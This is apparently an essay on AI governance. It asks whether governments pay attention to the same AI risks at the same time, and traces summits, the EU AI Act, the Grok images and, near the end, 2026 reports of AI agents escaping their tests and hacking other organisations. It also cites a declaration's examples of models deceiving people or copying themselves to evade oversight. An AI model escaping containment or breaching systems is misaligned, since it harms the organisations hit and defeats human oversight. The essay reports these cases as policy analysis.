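Speeches at the UN General Debate are easier to compare, since every government speaks on the same occasion. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that about 39 speeches mentioned AI in 2023, compared with two mentions in 2017. But AI was not yet a leading subject in 2023. According to UN Geneva's *AI reveals world's top 3 universal concerns* (2023), an analysis of speeches by 178 leaders and ministers that year found that their shared concerns were climate, development and peace. Because the debate takes place once a year, the speeches also cannot show in which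 months a government was paying attention.

### Which risks governments write about

In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) examined 63 strategic documents on AI that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020. He looked for the focusing events and statistics that officials used to explain why AI needed a policy. The great majority of these concerned economic gains or competition with other countries, and hardly any concerned social or ethical harm. The documents often called for ethical AI in general terms but less often proposed specific measures to achieve it.

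Accidents therefore played little part in starting American AI policy. They may still have had some influence, because officials writing a strategy tend to cite the reasons that suit a decision they have already made.

A later and much larger study, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), checked 684 U.S. federal documents, dated January 2020 to 20 January 2026, against a list of 24 risks. It used a language model to classify whether each document mentioned each risk and, if so, whether the document set out measures against that risk in detail, which usually meant at least a paragraph. The table gives some of the results.

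| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems and weak security | 332 (49%) | 73 |
| Competitive pressure to develop AI quickly | 251 (37%) | 41 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 (19%) | 50 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 48 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human interests | 38 (6%) | 10 |
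| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 (5%) | 7 |

Ten of the 684 documents covered loss of control in detail, though it is the risk that would most clearly need an international agreement. The count includes both laws and bills that never passed. It leaves out secret documents and general laws that also apply to AI, so a risk with a low count may still be regulated. It also combines six years and three presidential terms, which hides any change of emphasis between them.

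Measured attention to jobs depends heavily on what researchers count. By 2026, a third of parliamentary speeches on AI dealt with work, while only 5 percent of the American documents mentioned inequality or worse jobs as a risk. Some of that difference must come from comparing speeches, many of them about the benefits of AI, with legal texts about harms.

*Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports by US state committees on AI with research papers on how people use computers. Misinformation came up in 44 percent of the reports and 46 percent of the papers. AI pursuing its own goals came up in 48 percent of the papers but in none of the reports.

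African governments mainly discuss AI in terms of development. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) covers 35 speeches, press releases and statements that ten governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026, and the national AI strategies of thirteen countries. Every strategy put heavy emphasis on economic development. On safety, the paper rated two strategies high (Nigeria's and Morocco's), five medium and six low. The risks that governments raised were mostly near-term, such as disinformation, biased decisions, loss of privacy and lost jobs. Governments said little about highly capable systems or the concentration of power in a few companies. This fits the earlier point by Wilkinson and colleagues that many developing countries care more about access to AI than about rules.

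The African sample is small, with about three public statements per government, and includes only occasions when AI was the main subject. Ratings can also depend on the type of document. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, while its leaders' speeches scored low. Neither score measures what the government would spend money on or accept in a negotiation.

According to *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025), the release of powerful generative models in late 2022 and early 2023 set off fears of an existential threat to humanity, and the British government changed its approach to governing AI in response. A study of one country cannot separate the effect of those fears from that of other possible causes, such as the prime minister's wish to lead on the subject. African governments saw the same releases, but most treated AI as a chance to catch up economically, which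 suggests that governments can attend to different things even when the same event reaches them at the same time.

The press may reinforce such differences. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, extracted 47,731 descriptions of harm from news articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Broad social harms were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related harms, harmful content and effects on people's thinking. Existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental harms. All the articles were in English, and the team could download only about a quarter of those it had selected, because of paywalls and dead links. The sample is therefore weak evidence of what ministers in countries such as Brazil or Japan read. The speeches that Chueri and Törnberg analysed in their original languages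 are better evidence for countries where English is not the main language.

### Which direction, and which party

Two governments can discuss the same risk equally often and want opposite things. In Chueri and Törnberg's data, speakers in Spain, Chile, Belgium and Italy were among the likelier to describe AI as a threat to work, while those in the United States, Canada, Taiwan and Germany leaned strongly towards opportunity. Differences between parties were at least as striking. Among speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left described a threat. Between 80 and 86 percent of those from conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical right parties described an opportunity. (A speech could do both.)

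An election could therefore reverse a government's direction on AI without changing how much it talks about AI. The reversal may be smaller than expected from the speeches, since governing parties were more favourable to AI than opposition parties of the same type. A party that warns about AI in opposition might become more favourable once in office, although the study cannot show that taking office causes the change.

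In the United States, AI became a party issue only gradually. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied four debates over AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support from both parties. Neither party had a settled position yet, so advocates could attach AI to whichever existing policy field was least contentious. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff call this tactic "subsystem shopping". Agreement became harder as lobbying grew more organised and proposals moved from studying AI to restricting it.

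Only 129 of the 7,355 invited legislators took part, and those interested in AI were presumably more likely to reply. The case studies cover only laws that passed, which probably makes the early years look more harmonious than they were. Even so, the direction of change matters for international agreements, because a new president has little reason to undo a predecessor's commitments on a subject that isn't partisan. The American record on disinformation shows how quickly that can change.

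### Whether the public leads

The hypothesis assumes that governments respond to what alarms their own public. Schiff (2024) tested this for the United States in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, with 4.9 million tweets about AI by members of the public and 1,477 by members of Congress from 2017 to 2019. Schiff mainly used vector autoregression, which forecasts each series of tweets from its own past, then checks whether adding the other's past improves the forecast. The public leads if its past tweets help predict what Congress tweets next.

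Public attention predicted congressional attention to AI in general and to its economic aspects. It did not predict congressional attention to ethical questions, which appeared in 28 percent of Congress's tweets about AI but only 5 percent of the public's. So members of Congress were discussing the harms of AI more than the public was, and were responding to something other than public attention. Schiff cautions that prediction does not prove causation. Congress as a whole also posted little more than one tweet about AI a day, and the study ends three years before ChatGPT's release.

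Opinion surveys point to a possible gap between voters and politicians. Chueri and Törnberg cite several in which citizens supported slowing or regulating AI. In parliament, 55 percent of the responses speakers proposed involved promoting or investing in AI, and 22 percent involved restricting it. Chueri and Törnberg warn that the surveys cover different people, countries and years, so the gap may not be real. A one-off poll also can't test the timing hypothesis, even if it covers dozens of countries. It can show whether Italians worry more than Koreans in a given spring, but not whether their worries rise and fall together. Testing that would require asking the same question in the same countries every month or so.

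### A test of whether attention coincides

None of these studies measures synchrony, meaning whether attention to a given AI risk rises and falls together in different countries, and there appears to be no published dataset that does. The raw material exists, however. Chueri and Törnberg recorded the date of every speech and plan to release their data. *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (2026) describes a collection of speeches from 28 European parliaments, sorted into 21 broad policy topics, which researchers could search for AI. A test might go as follows:

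1. Label each speech on AI by the risk it concerns, using one list of risks for all countries, and by whether the speaker wants more rules or fewer.
2. For each country and month, calculate the share of all speeches that concerns each risk. Raw counts would fall to zero whenever a parliament went on holiday.
3. Remove the long-term trend from each series.
4. Calculate the correlation between each pair of countries, which is 1 if they move in perfect step and 0 if their movements are unrelated. Do this for the same month and for delays of up to six months, to see whether one country follows another.
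5. Compare the correlations before and after major events, using a list of events drawn up in advance.

The third step matters because attention to AI has been growing nearly everywhere. Suppose two parliaments both follow the average rise from 1.06 to 1.70 percent of speeches, while unrelated local news typically moves each one's monthly figure by 0.15 points in either direction. Their monthly figures would have a correlation of about 0.6, even though their peaks were unrelated.

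Chance has the opposite effect, making parliaments look less synchronized than they are. Chueri and Törnberg's word lists found 19,411 speeches, or about 15 per parliament per month, and chance alone typically moves a count that size by about four. If real changes in attention are also about that large, two parliaments whose attention rose and fell together perfectly would show a correlation of only 0.5. For a single risk with four speeches a month and proportionally similar changes, the correlation would be about 0.2. Researchers who didn't adjust for this would find many mismatches that aren't real.

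Comparing the months around one event is harder still, because with six months of data, two unrelated series will typically have a correlation of about 0.45, positive or negative. The test would have to pool many events and many pairs of countries.

Researchers also need to date events carefully. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that reports of 75 self-driving car incidents in a public database appeared on average 170 days after the incident. Because the database relies largely on media reports, a researcher who took events from it would tend to pick those that had already attracted attention, and might look for the response in the wrong months. It is safer to date each event from the day the public learned of it, and to include serious incidents that got little coverage.

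High correlations between countries' attention to each risk in the same month would seriously weaken the timing hypothesis, because governments would mostly be paying attention together. High correlations for AI as a whole but low ones for each risk would suggest that governments were attending to AI at the same time but focusing on different risks. If countries' attention moved together but their speakers wanted opposite things, the mismatch would be in their aims. The timing hypothesis predicts low correlations throughout, with peaks that follow local scandals and elections. Even if the data fit that prediction, researchers would still have to show that negotiations went better in months when attention coincided.

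The test would work worst for the United States and China. China's full legislature meets for only a week or two each year, and its members do not debate in public as members of Congress do. Researchers could use government documents or the party press instead, but those are evidence of what the leadership wants people to read, which may not be what worries it.

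## AI summits and national AI laws, 2022 to early 2026

Nobody has measured month by month whether governments focus on the same AI risks at the same time. The next best evidence is what they decided and signed, and when. The table lists the main decisions of the United States, the EU, Britain and China alongside the events and elections that might have prompted them.

| Date | Event or election | Decisions |
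|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | China issues rules on deepfakes |
| March–May 2023 | GPT-4 and two open letters on AI's dangers | China drafts rules for generative AI; Britain proposes no new law |
| June–August 2023 | | European Parliament votes for rules on models like GPT; Britain announces a safety summit; China's rules take effect |
| 30 October–2 November 2023 | Bletchley summit | US executive order; all four sign a declaration |
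| December 2023 | | EU negotiators reach a deal on the AI Act |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit; Britain calls an election | EU gives the Act final approval; China attends Seoul but does not sign |
| June–July 2024 | European and British elections | Labour takes office in Britain, promising a law on the most powerful models |
| November 2024 | US election | Presidents Biden and Xi agree that humans should control nuclear weapons |
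| January 2025 | Trump takes office; DeepSeek releases R1 | US revokes the executive order |
| February 2025 | Paris summit | EU and China sign; US and Britain do not |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit | All four sign |

### ChatGPT in four capitals

For years Jack Clark, a founder of the AI company Anthropic, had given AI tutorials for lawmakers in Washington, which usually drew only a few congressional aides. After ChatGPT went viral, lawmakers packed the room, according to the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald. ChatGPT resembles a shared shock in that it reached governments everywhere within weeks, but it fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event only loosely because it had done little visible harm.

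In 2023, two open letters warned of the harm AI might cause. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

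Britain's response to AI changed quickly. A government white paper of 29 March 2023 proposed no new AI law and left the subject to existing regulators. On 7 June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety. There was no election or change of governing party in between, so the most likely causes are fears that AI could cause human extinction and Sunak's own ambition.

Officials in Brussels had already been working on the AI Act for two years when ChatGPT raised the question of what the law should cover. The answers dealt much more with fundamental rights, copyright and transparency about AI-generated content than with human extinction.

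China's rules on synthetic media were a response to deepfakes, not ChatGPT. The internet regulator published a draft in January 2022 and signed the final version on 25 November, five days before ChatGPT came out. China's next rules, on generative AI, were a response to ChatGPT and its Chinese imitators. The regulator published a draft on 11 April 2023, less than four weeks after the search company Baidu unveiled a chatbot, and the final rules took effect on 15 August.

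China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and those that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment. The regulator softened the draft by exempting systems that the public cannot use and by asking companies to take measures to improve accuracy instead of requiring true and accurate output. Rules on labelling AI-made content took effect in September 2025, and an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI from January 2026. This steady sequence looks more like the work of a permanent office than reactions to shocks, although ChatGPT's release probably determined the timing of the 2023 rules.

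China and the EU each responded to ChatGPT through work already under way, China on online speech and the EU on product rules. Britain had no AI bill in progress, which may have left Sunak freer to choose his subject. ChatGPT drew the attention of all three in the same months, but they focused on different subjects.

### Late changes to the AI Act

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 proposed regulating AI according to its use. It would have required companies to meet safety requirements if their systems helped with hiring, school admissions or policing, but would have left the general-purpose models behind chatbots largely unregulated. In early 2023, Politico's *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* described rulemakers reworking the plan.

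The question was older than that suggests. Members of the European Parliament had been debating general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, according to *Byte by byte* (2023) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. EU governments had just agreed among themselves to regulate such models when ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT sped up a change that officials had already begun, as the ozone hole had.

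In March 2023 the two members leading the European Parliament's work on the AI Act proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would cover many harmless activities. In May the committees settled on separate duties for foundation models (large models that others adapt to many uses), by 84 votes to 7 with 12 abstentions. According to the Parliament's *AI Act* press release, developers would have to reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of generative models would also have to disclose that content was AI-made, design their models not to produce illegal content, and publish summaries of the copyrighted material used in training. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June.

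By October, France, Germany and Italy opposed strict rules for these models. Together they could form a blocking minority among EU governments, according to GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* (2023), and one member of Parliament called their stance "a declaration of war".

France itself had proposed extending the Act to general-purpose models 18 months earlier (Kraus 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). Emmanuel Macron was president throughout. In the meantime the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, Cédric O, a former minister in Macron's government, was warning that compliance costs could kill the company. Germany also had a start-up to protect, Aleph Alpha. The arrival of a national champion, rather than an election or a lapse of attention, explains the French reversal.

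Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. It required all developers of general-purpose models to meet basic transparency requirements, with an exception for free, open-source models (Deutsch, 2023, *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT*). Developers of models that posed a systemic risk, one that could spread widely through society, would sign up to a code of conduct, which Fortune (2023) described as voluntary. The three governments had thus weakened the rules for general-purpose models without removing them.

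Deadlines helped the EU pass its AI Act. Newsday (2023) reported that negotiators were scrambling to finish before Spain's turn in the EU's rotating presidency ended at the close of 2023. The European elections of June 2024 set a later deadline, and this case fits the earlier finding that EU laws pass faster before those elections. EU governments gave the Act final approval on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

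### Four days in autumn 2023

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It gave more than 50 federal bodies over 100 tasks, according to Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*. Its strongest section, printed in the Federal Register (2023), used a law on defence production to make companies report to the government on their most powerful models:

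- They had to describe their training plans and how they protected the model from theft.
- They had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Until official testing guidance existed, these had to include tests relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and the possibility that a model might copy itself.
- The duty applied by default to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

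The EU's final Act also uses computing power to identify dangerous models, but it presumes systemic risk from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Officials on both sides evidently drew on the same ideas, as one would expect if Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs were active in both places.

On the same day, the G7, a group of seven large democracies, published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Kraus reports that Ben Buchanan, then a White House adviser, later said the code drew heavily on promises AI companies had made to the Biden administration that summer. In this case, other governments adopted much of a text that one government already had, while all of them were interested.

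Delegates from 28 countries and the EU met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The signatories of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) included the United States, China, Britain, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned problems of control. They promised to build a shared understanding of the risks and to meet again in 2024, with the next hosts already confirmed (UK government, 2023). The Deccan Herald summed up the outcome as an agreement to keep talking.

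China was not part of the second day's more practical agreement. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies or laboratories that supported testing the next generation of AI models before and after release. Governments were to work on this with others that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". So even in the week when the main governments were paying the most attention to the same risk, those that wanted to test AI models together chose partners whose interests matched their own.

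The United States and its European allies also had trouble coordinating, though both were paying close attention to AI in spring 2023. That May, American and EU officials met in Luleå, Sweden, and Margrethe Vestager, who headed the EU's digital policy, said a shared code of conduct would be ready "within weeks". Months later it had not appeared, although the G7 code partly took its place. According to one attendee, the American secretary of state complained at the meeting that EU rules could hurt American companies, and a European commissioner replied that the United States could not dictate European policy.

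### Seoul and the elections of 2024

Britain and South Korea held separate sessions for leaders and ministers at the Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024. The ten countries and the EU that had backed safety testing at Bletchley issued the leaders' declaration. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a second statement. Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories, but Brazil, Ireland and China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign. Chinese officials did attend and take part in the safety discussions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

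The ministers in Seoul went further than anyone had at Bletchley. They planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards, and to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Their text, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), gives two examples of severe risk. A model might help people without a state's resources to obtain chemical or biological weapons, or humans might lose control of a model that evades oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the signatories.

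The Paris summit opened less than nine months later. In between, the EU, Britain, France and the United States held national or European elections. The Paris statement does not mention thresholds.

This is the best case in the record for the timing hypothesis, because governments had agreed on a task, set a date and then become busy with other things. But the timing of the elections is a weaker explanation than it seems, because France set the agenda in Paris and had been planning a broader summit well before the American vote. Companies, which did not face elections, did better at keeping their own Seoul promises. Sixteen had agreed to publish, by the Paris summit, how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. Meta released its framework a week before the summit opened, which suggests that the date worked as a deadline for companies that still intended to keep their promise.

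Labour won the British election of 4 July 2024, but AI policy hardly changed at first. The party had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, which was more than the Conservatives had offered, but it had not introduced a bill by early 2026.

The American election of 5 November 2024 mattered more. Biden was then an outgoing president whose party had lost, but on 16 November he and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their officials had held talks on AI in Geneva that May. As with the G20 meeting of 2008, an outgoing president could still reach an agreement abroad when the other side wanted it and no legislature had to approve it.

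### January 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025) cancelled 78 presidential orders and memoranda, including this one. Its stated reasons concern diversity programmes, borders, climate policy and the economy, and AI appears only in the title of the cancelled order. But the revocation was deliberate. The Republican platform had promised it in July 2024, and on 23 January 2025 Trump signed a new order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

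Trump was able to end the order without a vote in Congress because Biden had issued it by executive action. The Framework on disinformation could also be ended without a vote.

Also on 20 January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. A week later, shares of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, had a record loss. A prominent Trump donor called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". In China it was a national success, and Xi included DeepSeek's founder among the businesspeople he met the following month. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company's chatbot blocked over privacy concerns.

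ChatGPT had led governments to focus on different parts of the problem, whereas DeepSeek made most of them fear falling behind. A shared shock like this focuses governments on the same subject at the same time, but it also gives each of them a reason to avoid limits on itself. The hypothesis does not obviously account for this effect, because it holds that matching attention helps governments agree.

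However, DeepSeek's influence is easy to overstate. France had turned against strict rules in 2023, and Republicans had already promised to revoke Biden's order. The White House announced Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, on 21 January, before Nvidia's shares fell. R1 gave people who wanted faster development a better argument, but most of them already held that view.

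### Paris and New Delhi

France and India chaired the summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The 27 EU governments had taken less than two days to approve its non-binding statement, in a written procedure that opened on 5 February and closed the next evening, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists 57 countries as signatories, including China, India, Japan and Canada, but not the United States or Britain. The two governments publicly gave opposing reasons. Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" and warned that restrictions could paralyse the technology. A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security well enough.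 Some observers suspected that Britain wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington, though it may have had both motives.

The February 2026 summit in New Delhi brought the major powers back together. The United States, China, Britain, the EU, Russia and Iran all endorsed its declaration, which came out late on 21 February, a day after most people expected it. At that point 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it, and three more countries had joined by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

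Word counts give a crude measure of the change. "Risk" or "risks" appears 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, once in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi Declaration, at least in the copy from the Embassy of India in Belgrade (*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026). The Bletchley text is longer, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference. The word "safety" is also absent from the New Delhi text, while "voluntary" appears ten times. That text covers access to computing resources, skills, science, energy use and economic growth, with a short passage on secure and trustworthy AI.

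Word counts don't distinguish diplomatic courtesies from commitments, and the host's priorities affected each text. India spoke for many countries that worry mainly about being excluded from AI, a concern that also appears in African governments' strategies. For them, the New Delhi summit was a gain in attention. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler et al., 2026) treats the Paris and Delhi summits as signs of growing international engagement. According to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), however, the AI100 project, a periodic assessment of AI run from Stanford University, found in November 2026 that talks on AI safety had made no progress, that the declarations had no legal force, and that discussion had moved from safety to economic benefits.

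Both assessments can be right, because they concern different things. Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the number of endorsing countries tripled, but the content of the declarations narrowed to what every government could sign without changing its policy. In Putnam's terms, the organisers found a text inside every win-set by leaving out the subjects on which the win-sets did not overlap.

### How long were the main governments attentive together?

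In December 2023 Carrier Management (2023) described the United States, Britain, China and the G7 as having joined the EU in a race to draw up guardrails. Attention to AI in general has probably overlapped ever since. Attention to catastrophic misuse or loss of control is another matter, and for that the signatures give a rough answer:

- **All four governments.** They signed a text on these risks on 1 November 2023. China was still discussing AI risk with the United States in Geneva and with others in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign there. The overlap therefore lasted between a few days and six and a half months.
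- **The United States, Britain and the EU.** Their overlap lasted from the executive order of 30 October 2023 until its revocation on 20 January 2025, a little under fifteen months.

Signatures are an imperfect sign of attention. A government can sign out of politeness, and China may have declined to sign in Seoul because the group was largely Western. Xi had launched a rival set of principles, the Global AI Governance Initiative, two weeks before Bletchley. Sunak chaired part of the Bletchley summit himself and the United States sent its vice president, while China sent a vice minister of science and technology.

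In those months, governments agreed on the Bletchley and Seoul texts and the G7 code and set up several safety institutes. Companies made their promises, a joint scientific report on AI risk came out, and the UN General Assembly passed a resolution by consensus in March 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were also among the first to sign a binding treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, in September 2024, two months into Britain's new government and two months before the American election. Negotiators had been working on it since 2022. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the United States had sought exemptions for private companies.

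The Chernobyl conventions took less time than that, but their drafters started from guidelines that had already been agreed, and no such text existed for frontier AI in 2023. This lack of preparation is a fair explanation for why governments missed the chance, but there is no sign that any of the four wanted a binding treaty on frontier AI that winter, and the allies were already separating their testing plans from China's.

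### Too small a window, or different aims

Just after the 2024 American election, Anton Leicht, a policy researcher in Germany, concluded in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that the policy window opened by ChatGPT had been too small for safety advocates' ambitions. California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful models, had failed. Biden's executive order on AI was in danger, and the AI Act was unpopular in the EU countries that mattered most for AI. Britain was the only exception, because Labour had mostly kept its predecessor's commitments.

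Leicht blamed timing, but in a different sense from the hypothesis. In this account, each country's window came too early for the technology, and whether the windows in different countries overlapped matters little. Advocates sought rules for systems that did not exist yet, so they had to describe frightening scenarios to win support. They lost credibility when evidence suggested that current models gave only limited help with biological weapons. Such rules require paperwork and reporting immediately, while their benefits lie in the future. The campaigns also produced an organised opposition that will be ready for the next attempt. Leicht thinks advocates should have concentrated on safety institutes, which gain expertise and make fewer enemies.

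Overambition does not explain the international results either, because the international ambitions were small. The AI Act, the most demanding instrument of the period, passed. Officials had drafted it before the policy window opened, as one would expect from Kingdon's account.

Policy changed direction, but attention to the subject probably did not fade, since Stanford's counts of legislative mentions and congressional witnesses did not collapse after 2023.

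Kraus's main alternative explanation is that the new American administration distrusted both regulation and international institutions, and allies that wanted good relations with Washington had reason to follow its lead. Kraus also sees older causes, including industry lobbying, evidence that AI was profitable and militarily useful, and fear of falling behind the United States and China. Chatham House similarly links the EU's softer approach to investment becoming a stronger draw than comprehensive policy.

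A new government with different aims explains only one of the four main changes of position well. The United States reversed itself in 2025 on the day a new president took office. France turned against strict model rules in 2023 under the same president, and China stopped signing the main safety texts in 2024 under the same leader. Britain declined to sign in Paris under a new government, but that government had mostly continued its predecessor's policy for seven months. Changing interests explain France's shift and probably China's, and pressure from Washington may explain part of Britain's.

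Election dates are most useful for explaining when the American reversal happened. As with the disinformation Framework, aligned dates would not have prevented it, and Macron would still have wanted room for Mistral. A different calendar might have saved the work on thresholds if ministers and officials had used the nine months after Seoul to finish it, but the new American government would still have needed to accept the result in Paris.

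Leicht's advice to choose the moment carefully assumes that there will be later opportunities, and that AI's dangers will grow gradually enough for people to see a moderate harm before a severe one. Leicht concedes that the argument is less persuasive if capabilities jump.

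## Two AI shocks that reached many governments at once in 2026

Leicht assumed that advocates of AI safety would get further opportunities, and two came in 2026. In January, governments in Asia, Europe and North America reacted to sexual images of real people made with the chatbot Grok. From July, news spread that several companies' AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers. Each time, many governments faced the same kind of event in the same weeks. If simultaneous attention is enough to produce joint action, both cases should have led to it.

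### The Grok images

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, also answers requests on X, Musk's social network. In the last days of 2025, X's users discovered that it would alter photographs other people had posted, and many asked it to undress the women in them. Some of the images showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

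| Date in 2026 | Government | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India | Gives X 72 hours to review Grok and report back |
| 2 January | France | Ministers refer the images to prosecutors, who search X's Paris offices on 3 February |
| 8 January | EU | The Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok, and opens a formal investigation on 26 January |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia, Malaysia | Block Grok |
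| 12 January | Britain | The regulator Ofcom opens an investigation; a law against creating such images takes effect on 6 February |
| 13–14 January | United States | The Senate passes a bill that would let victims sue; California's attorney general opens an investigation |
| Mid-January | Philippines | Blocks Grok |

These governments could move quickly because none of them needed a foreign government's consent and most already had a law to use, as the FCC did after the fake Biden call. X gave way in stages, limiting Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers on 9 January and saying on 14 January that Grok would stop putting real people into revealing clothing. By 1 February Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had all lifted their blocks in return for assurances. The assurances had little effect at first. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards still got sexualised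 images of people, even after telling it that those people had not consented.

Little of this became joint action. In late February about 60 data protection authorities issued a joint statement reminding companies that privacy law covers AI-made images of real people. It created no new duties, and the regulators who issued it already worked together through a network. The US Senate vote was unanimous, but some US officials treated talk of a British ban on X as an attack on free speech.

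The exception is the EU's ban on "nudification" apps. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. The proposal contained no such ban, but the European Parliament and EU governments added one after the outcry over Grok. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and the ban on 2 December, according to the Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Companies that break one of the Act's prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

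The EU went from outcry to ban in eleven months, which is quick for EU law, because a suitable bill was already moving, as Kingdon would expect. The 27 governments already legislate together, so nobody had to set up a negotiation. Britain had announced its own ban on such tools in December 2025, before most people had heard of the Grok images.

The case is weaker evidence about the timing hypothesis than it first seems. Governments were all paying attention in the same month, and their interests hardly conflicted, since none wanted to defend the images. They still made no wider agreement, probably because they had little need for one. A single company was responsible, and any country with enough users could punish it at home.

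### Agents that left their tests

National blocks are no help against an AI agent that gets out of a company's test environment abroad and into computers at home. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists several cases from the summer, and Australian and American press reports add others:

- In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to the Australian magazine Information Age.
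- In July a group of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI itself and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models.
- Anthropic found that its own models had compromised three other organisations that same month.
- OpenAI agents also took over a German website, which became public in early September.
- Google's Gemini and Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, acted outside the intended limits of safety tests. Britain's AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent in tests of its own.

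By mid-October OpenAI alone had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune.

These incidents fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than ChatGPT did. They were sudden, did some harm, and revealed the possibility of much worse. Their timing fits the definition less well, because the public learned of them one at a time, weeks or months late. Companies' disclosures determined when governments paid attention more than the breaches did, and many disclosures came in September. A researcher who dated the shock from the Australian breach would look for a response three months too early.

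The two shocks also drew far more attention than research on natural disasters would suggest for events that killed nobody. One likely reason is that people inside the companies were warning about AI too. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that in September an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest and a senior safety researcher there put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at 10 percent.

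The EU's Digital Omnibus, which came into force in the month of the Hugging Face breach, also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028. This apparent move in the opposite direction was mostly coincidence. The Commission had proposed a delay eight months earlier, in response to complaints from industry and the late arrival of technical standards. The postponed duties govern how AI is used, and would have done little about models escaping from a laboratory's tests. The Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models had applied since August 2025.

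### The calls to slow down

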